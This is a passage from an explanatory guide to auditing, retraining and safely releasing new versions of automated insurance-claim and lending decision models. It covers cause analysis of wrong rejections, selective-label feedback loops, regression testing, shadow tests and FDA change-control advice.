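The first thing to check is the audit itself. If new reviewers joined that month or someone rewrote their instructions, the measured share could rise even though the system hadn't changed. A sudden improvement should be checked too. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that raises an alert when quality scores jump upwards, because a data fault is more likely than a real improvement.

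If the audit is sound, reviewers can assign a cause to every wrong rejection and compare the count for each cause with an earlier period. For example, they could check 600 rejections from the four weeks before a rise in wrong rejections and 600 from the four weeks after it.

| Cause of the wrong rejection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing input | 12 | 14 |
| Misread document | 10 | 37 |
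| Outdated rule | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold too strict | 16 | 15 |
| Gap in the training data | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 90 |

Misread documents account for 27 of the 30 additional errors. The table also shows 53 errors from other causes, which are usual but just as wrong.

A suspected cause is a guess until engineers test it by correcting only that fault and checking whether the decision changes. For the 37 claims, they can type in what the documents actually say and run the system again. If it now accepts 35 of them, misreading caused those 35 rejections. Engineers can test for a missing page or an old rule in the same way.

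### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each cause needs its own repair, and most need a temporary measure while engineers work on it.

| Cause | Lasting remedy | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing input | Fix the form, scanner or database that supplies it | Staff decide claims from that source |
| Misread document | Fix the reading software, or retrain it if the document type is new | Staff read those documents |
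| Outdated rule | Change the rule | Suspend rejections under that rule |
| Threshold too strict | Move the threshold | Staff review rejections close to it |
| Gap in the training data | Retrain on corrected examples of those claims | Staff decide those claims |

Gao and colleagues likewise look at why Pinterest's system missed low-quality posts to decide whether the threshold, the model, the choice of training examples or the written policy needs to change.

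The two problems that are hardest to tell apart are a bad threshold and a bad model. If valid claims still score higher than invalid ones but the threshold is in the wrong place, lowering it will help, though more invalid claims will also be accepted. If the scores no longer separate valid claims from invalid ones, no threshold will work well. Xu's mortgage study makes a similar distinction. When borrowers in general repay earlier than predicted, the bank can adjust the overall level of the predictions, but when the scores become worse at identifying which borrowers will repay early, someone has to review the model. In monitoring that began in 2016, the test for the overall level raised an alarm after two years, both for a model retrained every January and for one left unchanged since 2015. The test for the scores never found that either model had fallen below the tolerance, although a more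 sensitive check detected some weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018.

Retraining is therefore the right answer to only some alarms. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for diagnosing tissue samples, calls it an option after the cause has been investigated. Retraining at every alarm could even do harm. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that keep learning from a stream of data. More correct alarms went with higher error in 12 of 29 set-ups and with lower error in only two. These are correlations, but they don't support changing a model whenever its data change.

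Suspension is for serious faults that can't be fixed quickly. NIST advises organisations to prepare a backup and decide what level of risk triggers a bypass or shutdown. A claims insurer can suspend only the system's rejections, so that the system still accepts claims but staff decide every claim it would have rejected. Reviewing 3,000 of these claims a week at half an hour each takes 1,500 hours, or about 40 full-time staff. Few insurers have that many reviewers available, so it helps to know the cause of the fault and suspend only the rejections it affects.

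### Reopening past claims

Repairing the system doesn't help the people it has already wrongly rejected, and helping them is the step organisations can most easily skip. In the example, reviewers audited 600 rejections and found that 37 were caused by misread documents. The system made 12,000 rejections in those four weeks, so each audited case represents 20, and the fault affected about 740 people (roughly 500 to 970, allowing for chance). The audit identified only 37 of them, and the other 700 or so have no reason to think their rejection letter was a mistake.

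To find them, the insurer can work through these steps:

1. Engineers establish when the fault began, from software logs if possible. The last week in which the CUSUM stood at zero is a rough guide, and the fault may well be older than the alarm.
2. They write a search that describes the fault, such as all rejections since 3 March in which the software read the new hospital invoice.
3. They test the search on the 37 known cases. If it finds only 33, it is probably missing about one affected claim in nine, and they should widen it.
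4. Staff decide the selected claims again, or the repaired system does so and staff check a random sample of its decisions.
5. The insurer pays the valid claims and writes to the claimants without waiting for them to appeal.

A wide search is usually better than a narrow one, which saves staff time but leaves some people with valid claims unpaid. If a wide search returns 2,000 claims, of which 740 are valid, staff will need about 1,000 hours to review them at half an hour each, and will spend most of that time confirming correct rejections. If no search can pick out the claims affected by the fault, the insurer can reopen every rejection of that type.

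The insurer should also waive its own deadlines for these claims, so that it doesn't end up unable to correct wrong denials, as states did with unemployment claims. To reopen a claim, the insurer also needs the original documents, the data the system extracted from them and the version of the system that made the decision. It can't recreate these after deleting them.

### Setting thresholds before the results arrive

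A manager who sees a share of 16% can always find a reason why 17% is the proper limit. Xu guarded against this by registering the study's tolerances before downloading any loan data. *MOSS* has warning and critical levels fixed in advance, one pair for sudden drops and another for slow declines that no single day would reveal. An insurer's plan for the system in this section might look like this:

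| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Inputs or the rejection rate change sharply | Audit 150 more of the affected rejections within a week |
| 27 errors in one week, or a CUSUM total of 13 | Start the cause analysis within two working days |
| Five errors with the same new cause in one week's sample | Staff take over those rejections, and engineers search for past cases |
| The confidence sequence for the share since release lies wholly above 12% | Staff decide all rejections until a repaired version passes its tests |

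Five errors in a sample of 150 correspond to about 100 people affected that week, so the rule in the third row applies even if the overall share hasn't changed. The numbers are only examples. An insurer should set them lower where a wrong rejection does more harm, since a limit that is tolerable for spectacles would be far too high for cancer drugs.

The last row is an absolute limit, which the plan needs because the charts only detect changes from the starting level, even if that level is too high. Choosing 12% means the insurer will tolerate up to 360 wrong rejections a week without stopping the system. Managers may find that hard to write down, but they still tolerate some number of wrong rejections without a written limit. The plan should also name a person who can stop the rejections without asking the department whose costs will rise.

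## Retraining on what the audit found

Suppose the cause analysis traces 300 of the wrong rejections each month to a gap in the training data. Retraining on corrected examples should prevent many of them, but it costs money and may introduce new faults, so the insurer has to work out whether and when a new version is worth it.

### Weighing errors against the cost of retraining

In the worked example, the insurer decides 100,000 claims a month. Suppose each wrong rejection costs $500, and a new version costs $300,000 in extra labels, computing and testing. If the new version prevents all 300 wrong rejections a month, it saves $150,000 a month and pays for itself in two months. If there is also a 10% chance that it wrongly rejects another 2,000 people before an audit catches the fault, the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 2,000 × $500 = $100,000, which extends the payback period to 2.7 months.

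The $500 has to include the harm to the claimant. An insurer that counted only its own money would record many wrong rejections as savings, and would conclude from the same calculation that it should never retrain.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the costs over a whole planning period:

total cost = *c* × number of retrainings + *e* × number of errors

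Here *c* is the cost of one retraining and *e* the cost of one error. With *N* decisions a month, the best schedule depends on the ratio *α* = *c* / (*e N*), which is 0.006 in the example. Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If training on one more month of data changes the error rate by at most *L*, the best schedule over *T* months contains at most

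*T* − √(*α* / *L*)

retrainings. Suppose an extra month of data prevents at most 4 errors per 100,000 claims. Over a year the limit is 12 − √(0.006 / 0.00004), which is below zero, so the insurer shouldn't retrain at all that year. If an extra month could prevent 300 errors, the limit would be ten retrainings, which is too loose to help. The formula is mainly useful for ruling retraining out.

Katz (2026) proposes a simpler rule in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, which is to retrain when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. In the example, waiting a month costs $150,000 and retraining costs $300,000, so an insurer following this rule would never retrain, even though the new version would pay for itself in two months. Katz notes that the rule covers only one period ahead and that a full solution could give a different threshold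 for retraining.

### Fixed schedules and triggers

Many organisations retrain on a fixed schedule, while others wait for a trigger such as a rise in errors. Dasari (2026) compared these policies in *When to Retrain*, using 3,933 runs on simulated data, network traffic and LendingClub loans. One trigger fired when recent errors passed a fixed threshold, and the other when a statistical test detected a change in the error rate. Each policy could retrain about 5, 10 or 20 times, and the right answers changed halfway through. The table gives accuracy on the simulated data after that change, for models that stayed the same between retrainings.

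| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical test | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The triggers did badly because they started retraining at the wrong time or not at all. The error threshold used between 66% and 77% of its allowed retrainings in response to random noise, before anything had changed, and the statistical test often missed gradual changes. The triggers' lead under repeated switching could be due to chance.

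Katz, who works at Airbnb, got the opposite result in a simulation. The trigger compared the live model with a second copy that kept learning from new data, and started retraining when the two differed enough. In all 72 scenarios that included a change, this policy cost less than a well-tuned fixed schedule, by 32% on average. Its cost was only 2.5% lower than that of a CUSUM chart. When nothing changed, the fixed schedule retrained the model 47 times in 200 periods, while the trigger retrained it between one and two times.

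The difference probably comes from the consequences of a false alarm. Dasari gave each policy a fixed number of retrainings, so an early false alarm used up one that the system needed later. In Katz's simulation, a false alarm wasted one retraining, but the trigger could fire again. Katz also tuned the triggers on many simulated histories of each scenario, whereas an insurer has only one history.

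Regol and colleagues instead predict the accuracy of the current model and of possible future ones from the record of a few earlier models, and retrain if retraining lowers the predicted total cost. Their method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets and came a close second on the other. On electricity price data, it retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost of retraining was low and 0.1 times when the cost was high. A standard drift detector retrained once on average in both cases because it ignores cost.

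One well-timed retraining can bring much of the benefit of retraining every year. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested update policies on loans issued from 2010 to 2018. The average area under the curve was 0.608 with no updates and 0.661 with yearly retraining. A trigger that led to one retraining and two recalibrations reached 0.641, about 60% of the gain. Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks applicants, and doing it every year without retraining left the score at 0.608. They chose the trigger's thresholds using the same nine years they tested it on, so a lender choosing thresholds in advance would probably do worse.

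For claims, a reasonable policy is to retrain on a slow schedule, perhaps twice a year, and also when an audit traces a new group of errors to the model. Dasari suggests combining schedules and triggers in this way but did not test it. The interval between scheduled retrainings must also be longer than the time needed to train and release a version. In Dasari's simulation, when that took 520 steps and retraining was scheduled every 500, half of the retrainings never started.

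Dasari also tried models that learned a little from each case as it arrived. For these models, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. But they got every label immediately, while an insurer gets labels for only a few of its rejections, weeks later.

### How retraining can reinforce a mistake

If the training data contain only accepted cases, retraining can make a bad model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows this with a toy example, adapted here to lending. Every applicant would repay a loan. Group A makes up 10% of applicants and group B makes up 90%.

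The lender's model has one adjustable number, *θ* (theta), which can be anything from 0 to, say, 5. It rates the chance of repayment at *σ*(*θ*) for group A and *σ*(−*θ*) for group B, where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and accepts anyone rated at 50% or more. The model is deliberately crude in that raising one group's rating always lowers the other's.

Suppose the lender starts with *θ* = 1. The model gives group A a 73% chance of repaying and group B a 27% chance, so the lender accepts group A and rejects group B. Everyone in group A repays. The lender then retrains by choosing the *θ* with the lowest average log loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what happened.

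| *θ* | Rating of group A | Rating of group B | Average loss, group A only | Average loss, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.313 | 1.213 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.007 | 4.507 |

The lender has labels only for group A, where the loss keeps falling as *θ* rises, so retraining picks *θ* = 5. The model now gives 90% of the applicants less than a 1% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. On the lender's data, the new version looks far better than the old one. With labels for everyone, retraining would have picked *θ* = 0, and the lender would have accepted every applicant. Repeating the process can't correct the error, because group B never gets a loan, so it never supplies a label.

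### When the model changes the data

The applicants in the toy case don't react to the model, but real ones often do. Performative predictions affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a default. The high rate then makes default more likely. Each new version of the model can change the data again, so retraining might never produce a stable model.

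Perdomo and colleagues worked out when it does. Let *D*(*θ*) be the data that people produce while model *θ* is in use, and *G*(*θ*) the model that results from retraining on all of those data. A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back, so that *G*(*θ*) = *θ*. For any two models *θ* and *φ*, under their conditions,

‖*G*(*θ*) − *G*(*φ*)‖ ≤ (*εβ* / *γ*) × ‖*θ* − *φ*‖

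The double bars measure the distance between two models' settings. The other letters stand for three quantities:

- *ε* is how much the data can shift when the model changes slightly.
- *β* is how strongly a shift in the data affects training.
- *γ* is how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model.

If *εβ* / *γ* is below 1, each retraining brings the model closer to a single stable model. At 0.5, the remaining distance at least halves each time, so at most about 3% is left after five rounds. So retraining settles if people react mildly to changes in the model and the training problem has one clear best answer. If either condition fails, it may never settle.

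A stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss on the data it produces.

Systems that accept or reject people usually break these conditions. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) explain that acting on a threshold can make outcomes jump, since a tiny change in a score can turn a rejection into an acceptance. They prove that an organisation can still reach a weaker kind of stability if it keeps several models and chooses among them at random. However, this method needs labels for everyone, and it could give two identical claimants different decisions, which an insurer would find hard to defend.

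### What missing labels break

When labels exist only for accepted cases, retraining no longer produces *G*(*θ*), so the convergence result doesn't apply. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the result of a single round can differ from *G*(*θ*) by the model's entire range, as in the toy case, where retraining picks 5 instead of 0.

One possible remedy is to keep the data from earlier versions of the model. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) found that this speeds up convergence when every case has a label. In a lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, keeping the older data did almost no better than training on only the latest accepted cases, probably because the earlier versions had rejected mostly the same people.

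Valdrighi and colleagues propose a worst-case method instead. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment. Training then uses approximately the value within those limits that makes the candidate model look worst. In the toy case, even limits of 0% and 100%, which require no assumptions, lower *θ* from 5 to about 0.1. The lender still rejects group B, but now rates it at 47%, just below the threshold. If the lender knows that at least 20% of group B would repay, *θ* falls to 0 and the lender accepts everyone.

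This method restores part of the guarantee. If *εβ* / *γ* is below 1, the distance to the stable model eventually stays within

*κ* / (1 − *εβ* / *γ*)

where *κ* (kappa) is the largest gap between a round of worst-case training and a round with all the labels. The gap has a smaller upper limit when the lender rejects fewer people or can set narrower limits. The model is then sure to stay near the stable one, but it may never settle.

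To narrow the limits, the method assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose 80% of accepted applicants with a certain profile repay, and the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between profiles. A rejected applicant two units away then has a chance between 50% and 100%. In the simulation, this assumption kept the model closer to the full-label result than any of the alternatives. However, lenders can't learn the maximum rate of change from the applicants they normally accept. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

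Insurance rules also have sharp cutoffs. A policy may cover a treatment up to the age of 65 and not after, so an insurer can't infer the right decision on a claim just outside the cutoff from one just inside it. An insurer that audits its rejections has real labels for some of them, and needs worst-case bounds only for kinds of claim with very few audits.

### Monthly retraining at Pinterest

In PinSieve, the Pinterest system that Gao and colleagues describe, labels are instead missing for posts that pass without review. Simple models first decide the easy posts. PinSieve then scores each remaining post for signs of low quality, passes those below a threshold, and sends the rest to human reviewers. Pinterest therefore has labels for most of the posts it sends to reviewers, but relies mainly on audits of a sample for the posts that pass.

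For each post, PinSieve stores:

- the model version, score, threshold, route and time period
- the answer from the reviewer or auditor, which of them gave it, and the audit probability
- a short summary of the context
- information for choosing training data, such as whether the model was uncertain.

Gao and colleagues report live results only for the scoring model, which replaced an older system after three weeks of shadow testing. The share of these posts that passed automatically rose from 20.5% to 42.0%, while the estimated share of bad posts missed fell slightly. Review productivity rose by 25.7%, costs fell by 16.2%, and results arrived the same day instead of the next.

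The retraining results come from an offline test on six months of stored data. For each month, a program chose 50,000 examples, updated the previous month's model on them, and tested the new model on the following month's posts. The table gives the average share of bad posts that each policy missed, corrected for audit probabilities.

| Training data | 30% of posts pass | 40% pass | 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
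| No retraining | 13.0% | 17.1% | 21.7% |
| Random selection | 8.6% | 13.0% | 17.7% |
| Guarded selection | 6.0% | 9.5% | 13.3% |

Guarded selection mixed a representative sample with recent posts and posts the model was unsure about. The program used a batch only if the batch's share of bad posts and spread of scores were close to those of normal traffic. Otherwise, it added more representative posts.

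A separate stress test on the last month indicates why those limits matter. When each model passed half the posts, the one trained mainly on its predecessor's errors missed 71.9% of the bad posts, while the one trained on randomly selected posts missed 15.6%. Passing half the posts by coin toss would miss only 50%, so the first model had learned to rate bad posts as safer than good ones.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the model learned from a distorted set of errors. Most of the labelled posts were ones the system had sent to reviewers, so many of the known errors were probably good posts that had looked bad. A model trained mostly on those could learn to treat bad-looking posts as fine. Similarly, an insurer that retrained its model only on wrong rejections might teach it to accept whatever it used to reject.

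The offline gains are large, but they cover one type of low-quality post. Gao and colleagues give no margins of error and don't report how guarded selection performed in live use.

### Mixing audit labels with older data

In the worked example, an audit of 400 rejections finds 92 wrong and confirms 308. The training set should include all 400, both the errors and the confirmed decisions. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) adapted small language models to a new task using records of whether their earlier answers had been right. On questions from bank customers, models that learned from both right and wrong answers were 2.6 percentage points more accurate than one that learned only from right answers.

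The insurer should leave the month's other 11,300 rejections out of the retraining data unless someone has reviewed them, because their only label is the system's own decision. It should also be wary of cases in which staff simply confirmed the system's recommendation. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a model on data that include its own outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases.

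Audited rejections need extra weight, because each stands for many others. The insurer could build a month's training set like this:

| Source | Cases used | Weight of each | Cases represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited rejections | 400 | 29.25 | 11,700 |
| One in ten accepted claims | 8,830 | 10 | 88,300 |

About 1% of the accepted claims are invalid, so the insurer should correct the labels of any that its audits have caught.

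The toy case shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose the lender accepts a random 5% of group B and learns that they all repay. Out of 1,000 applicants, it has 100 labels from group A and 45 from group B. With equal weights, retraining sets *θ* to 0.8 and the model still rejects group B. If each label from group B counts as 20, *θ* falls to 0 and the lender accepts everyone.

In Yuan's experiment, weights made no difference. A flexible model can fit each kind of case separately, while the toy model can do better on one kind only by doing worse on the other. An insurer may not know how flexible its model is in practice, so it should train one version with weights and one without, and compare them on audit cases that weren't used to train either.

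### Avoiding forgetting

A model can lose old abilities while it learns new ones, which researchers call forgetting. If an insurer retrains in September on the summer's claims alone, the new version may be worse at handling ski injury claims. Dasari saw a small effect of this kind on the LendingClub loans. Models that learned from every case were 71.5% accurate without retraining and 70.2% accurate with scheduled retraining, because each retraining used a small set of recent loans and discarded what the model had learned before.

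The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing older cases into each new training set. Random selection in the Pinterest test was a simple form of replay, and it beat no retraining by 4 percentage points. But the older cases must be labeled correctly under today's rules. If the insurer started covering hearing tests in January, last year's correct rejections of those tests would teach the model the old rule. Someone has to relabel those cases or remove them.

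Engineers who adapt a language model often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Research cited by Yuan finds that LoRA reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it, so engineers also need to check how a model adapted this way handles older kinds of claim.

### Keeping some audit cases for testing

If engineers train on every audited case, they have no fair way to test the retrained model, because a model can do well on cases it has memorised. The audit program should assign a random quarter of the cases to a test set as soon as it selects them, and never move them to the training set. All claims from the same patient should go in the same set, because training on one claim could reveal the answer to a nearly identical claim in the test set.

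In the example, this reserves 100 rejections a month for testing. That is enough to estimate the share of rejections that were wrong to within about 8 percentage points, or 2.4 points after a year if the system doesn't change. The test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If engineers try 50 versions and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, so the final check should use cases that arrived after they chose.

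Choosing between two finished versions requires few labels, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. Suppose an old and a new version give different answers on 40 audited claims, and the new one is right on 30 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would happen less than once in 400 comparisons.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to image recognition in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* One automatic update usually helped, but it cut accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6% when images of the same class arrived together. Using a few labels per batch to choose among the available versions gave 51.3% accuracy. Their analysis also shows that if the selection of labelled cases is badly biased, more labels only make it more certain that the wrong version is chosen. An insurer should therefore compare versions on randomly audited claims rather than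 on appeals.

### What a few thousand labels can do for a language model

An insurer that audits 400 rejections and 400 acceptances a month collects 9,600 labels a year, which leaves 7,200 for retraining if it sets aside a quarter for testing. By comparison, Pinterest first trained its model, which has 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 200,000 examples.

Yuan's results suggest that a few thousand labels can be enough to adapt a small model to a narrow task. With 5,000 recorded outcomes, a model with 0.6 billion parameters came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy it reached when trained on the right answer to every question. But Yuan simulated the outcomes from known answers, and a customer's question is easier to classify than a disputed medical bill.

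Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem in a small training set, because a language model can memorise them. When Yuan deliberately reversed some of the outcomes, the models memorised the errors if training went on too long. Yuan prevented this in all three runs by stopping when results on a separate set of outcomes no longer improved. An insurer that does the same needs a second reserved set, because the cases used to decide when to stop can't also be used for the final test.

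Engineers can sometimes get more from each label by training the model to give a reason as well as a verdict. In a test at Pinterest, this raised the share of posts that could pass automatically from 42.9% to 46.9% and lowered the share of bad posts missed from 9.6% to 8.7%. Another AI model wrote the reasons, and spot checks found that 7.8% of them were unreliable. Nearly half of those seemed to come from wrong labels, so checking the reasons can also uncover reviewers' mistakes.

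A year of audits produces few labels for rare claims, about 36 in the earlier ventilator example. A language model retrained on those 36 cases might memorise them without learning the rule behind them. It is usually better to state the rule in the model's instructions or send those claims to staff, and to use the 36 cases to check whether the change worked.

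## Testing and releasing the retrained version

In the worked example, the old version makes 3,700 errors in 100,000 claims. Suppose engineers run the retrained version on the same claims, and it corrects 1,500 of those errors but makes 800 new ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 95,500 | 800 | 96,300 |
| Old version wrong | 1,500 | 2,200 | 3,700 |
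| Total | 97,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |

Accuracy rises from 96.3% to 97.0%, but 800 people get a wrong decision where the old version would have given them a correct one. Researchers call such a case a regression or a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct decisions that the new version gets wrong, here 800 / 96,300, or 0.8%.

The average doesn't show how many regressions there are. A version that fixed 3,000 errors and added 2,300 would also be 97.0% accurate. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two updates with the same net effect on older cases, but one causes regressions in 1 of 10 cases and the other in 3 of 10. A test for forgetting that uses only the overall score would give them the same result.

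Accuracy also weights both kinds of error equally. Suppose 900 of the 1,500 corrected errors were payments of invalid claims, the other 600 were wrong rejections, and all 800 new errors are wrong rejections. Wrong rejections then rise from 2,700 to 2,900 even though the system is more accurate.

Blocking every version that has regressions would be a mistake, because the 1,500 people this version helps would keep getting wrong decisions. But the insurer should find out whether the 800 regressions have anything in common before it decides. If they are scattered, it may accept them because the system is better overall. If most are repeat claims for a treatment that it has been paying for, engineers can probably fix the fault before release.

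### Comparing the versions case by case

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether one version is really more accurate than another on the same labelled cases. Like the 40-claim comparison in the last section, it uses only the cases on which one version is right and the other wrong. If *b* is the number of errors fixed and *c* the number of new ones, the analyst calculates

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

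If the two versions were equally accurate, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A random 1,000 claims from the example would contain about 15 fixed errors and 8 new ones, which gives 2.1, so the improvement could be luck. With 4,000 claims, the numbers would be about 60 and 32, which gives 8.5. A result that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 comparisons.

The test can only show that *b* and *c* differ. A version that fixed 800 errors and added 800 would get a result near zero, as if nothing had changed, so the insurer should estimate the number of new errors separately. Finding 8 new errors in 1,000 claims implies about 350 to 1,600 a month.

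### New errors in updated language models

New versions of language models often fail tasks that the old versions solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of openly available models in six updates. Average accuracy rose in all six, by 4 to 29 percentage points. On one set of 164 programming tasks, the old versions solved 43 to 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. On another set of 500, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. The new versions therefore failed at least 8% of the tasks that the old versions had solved in the first set, and at least 6% in the second.

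These were fairly small models, released between 2023 and 2025, and the researchers used one answer per question. An insurer that retrains its own model on a few thousand corrected claims will usually change it less. But if the insurer rents a language model from a vendor, the change may be this large whenever the vendor replaces the model.

Sheng and Lu first used the old model's confidence to predict which answers would go wrong after an update, on the theory that regressions are mostly borderline cases. This worked fairly well on one multiple-choice test, with an area under the curve of 0.74 to 0.84 for the five closest updates. On the first set of programming tasks, the area ranged from 0.44, which is worse than guessing, to 0.64. Other signals did better on some tasks, but none was best on every task.

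Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they describe in detail, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the regressions. But the old model also got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right, so only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The researchers picked the signals after seeing the results, so an insurer choosing a signal in advance would probably do worse.

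A change elsewhere in the system can have similar effects. *RAGFlip* (2026) tested three newer search components on 6,484 questions for which an older one had found a relevant passage. The newer components missed the passage for 125 to 156 questions, which led to 19 to 33 new wrong answers, or 0.29% to 0.51% of all questions. In most of the other cases, the model reading the passages was already wrong with the older component. When it had been right, losing the passage made it wrong in 76 of 79 cases. An insurer whose system looks up policy clauses should therefore test the final decisions after a search upgrade, because a count of lost clauses would greatly overstate the harm.

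Engineers can try to prevent regressions during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that cap the negative flip rate or train the new model partly to imitate the old one. For claims, the new model should imitate only decisions that reviewers have confirmed. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that even a confident, correct prediction can become wrong if the boundary between categories shifts slightly, and that the risk is greatest when developers add new categories.

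### Tests before release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published some of the most detailed official advice on testing retrained models. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is for medical device manufacturers, but most of the steps would suit an insurer.

The new version should first decide a set of audited claims that the engineers have neither seen nor used for training. The FDA recommends fixing the pass marks in advance. If the new version misses one and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. This test can detect a general decline in accuracy, but it will miss errors too rare to appear in the sample, errors on new kinds of claim, and faults that exist only on the live servers.

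The FDA also recommends comparing the new version with both its predecessor and the original. Suppose the insurer lets the share of valid claims rejected rise by up to 0.3 percentage points with each release. Five releases in a row could pass while that share rose from 3% to 4.5%, and another 1,350 people a month would have valid claims rejected. A comparison with the original would show the total increase.

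Engineers then run regression tests, which are cases that earlier versions got wrong and the new version must get right. For each repaired fault, such as the misread hospital invoices, they keep several claims and run every later version on them. Some of these claims must stay out of the training data. The tests show whether an old fault has come back, but they can't detect faults that nobody has found yet, and a perfect score doesn't measure the error rate among ordinary claims.

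Analysts then compare the results by claim type, language, region and other groups. Suppose the 800 new errors include 60 of the month's 90 valid ventilator claims. Overall accuracy would change by only 0.06 percentage points, but a test on 36 ventilator claims saved from past audits would show about 24 wrong rejections. The FDA also asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they will test and how they will keep a gain on one measure from causing an unacceptable loss on another.

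Results for small groups are uncertain, and checking many groups makes a false alarm more likely, as checking every week does. With 20 groups and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A bad result for one group is a reason to label more of its claims before drawing a conclusion. Analysts also can't check groups that the records don't identify, such as people who filled in the form in their second language.

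### Why a reused test set becomes too favourable

Part of the best score among 50 versions is luck. Suppose all 50 are exactly 97.0% accurate in the long run and take the same test of 1,000 claims. Luck typically moves each score by about half a percentage point. If the scores varied independently, the best version would score about 98.2%, so it would appear to make 40% fewer errors than it really does. In practice, similar versions tend to fail on the same claims, so luck raises the best score by less than this.

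Reusing a test set can inflate the score even if the system is never trained on it. If engineers read the list of failed test claims, adjust the system until those claims pass, and test it again on the same set, the score will rise faster than accuracy on new claims. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

Running the final check on newly audited claims, as recommended earlier, avoids both problems. A test set stays useful for longer if engineers learn only whether a version passed, not which claims it failed.

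Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck, even if each attempt uses fresh cases. If each of ten versions that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The insurer should therefore record every attempt and treat a pass after nine failures with suspicion. The FDA lets manufacturers repeat a failed test if they establish that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the planned change.

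### Trying the new version on live claims

The next step is a shadow test, in which the old version still makes the decisions. This lets engineers find faults in the live set-up, such as a blank field or a wrong server, before those faults affect anyone. Gao and colleagues' new model at Pinterest went through such a test. They also require each candidate to do well on the following month's posts, because a retrained model "can regress silently".

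A shadow test also reduces the number of reviews needed to count regressions. Since the system can only accept or reject, exactly one version is right whenever the two disagree. In the example, they disagree on 2,300 of the month's claims. If reviewers label a random 300 of these, they will find about 104 new errors, which implies between 680 and 920 for the month. Reviewing 1,000 ordinary test claims gives a much wider range, from 350 to 1,600.

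The shadow test can't reveal the 2,200 errors that both versions make, because the versions agree on those claims. It also can't show how people will react to the new decisions, and a test in July will include few skiing injuries.

After that, the insurer can let the new version decide a random 5% of claims. If it rejected 30% of valid claims, it would affect 1,350 people a month, compared with 27,000 in a full release. A limited release can also show how people react, for example by giving up on a claim after a confusing new letter. The old version should keep running in the background on the same claims so that analysts can continue the paired comparison. An error that affects one claim in 10,000 would probably not occur among the month's 5,000 claims. A trial can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's did before the company withdrew a model in 2025.

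Before the release, engineers need to prepare and rehearse a return to the old version. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for this. Returning to the old version stops the new errors, but the insurer still has to reopen the claims that the new version wrongly rejected. The old version may also be out of date. If the insurer began to cover hearing tests in January, a copy saved in December will reject them. Going back also restores the 1,500 errors a month that the new version had fixed, so if the fault affects only a narrow group of claims, it may be better to keep the new version and have staff decide those claims.

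The insurer should audit more heavily for the first month or two after full release. Raising the monthly sample from 400 rejections to 1,200 cuts the margin of error from 4.1 percentage points to 2.4. Rejected claims that the old version would have accepted should have the highest audit probability, because every wrong rejection among them is a regression. The insurer should also audit some of the other rejections to find errors that both versions make. However, audits find a fault only after it has affected some claimants.

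### FDA's change control plans

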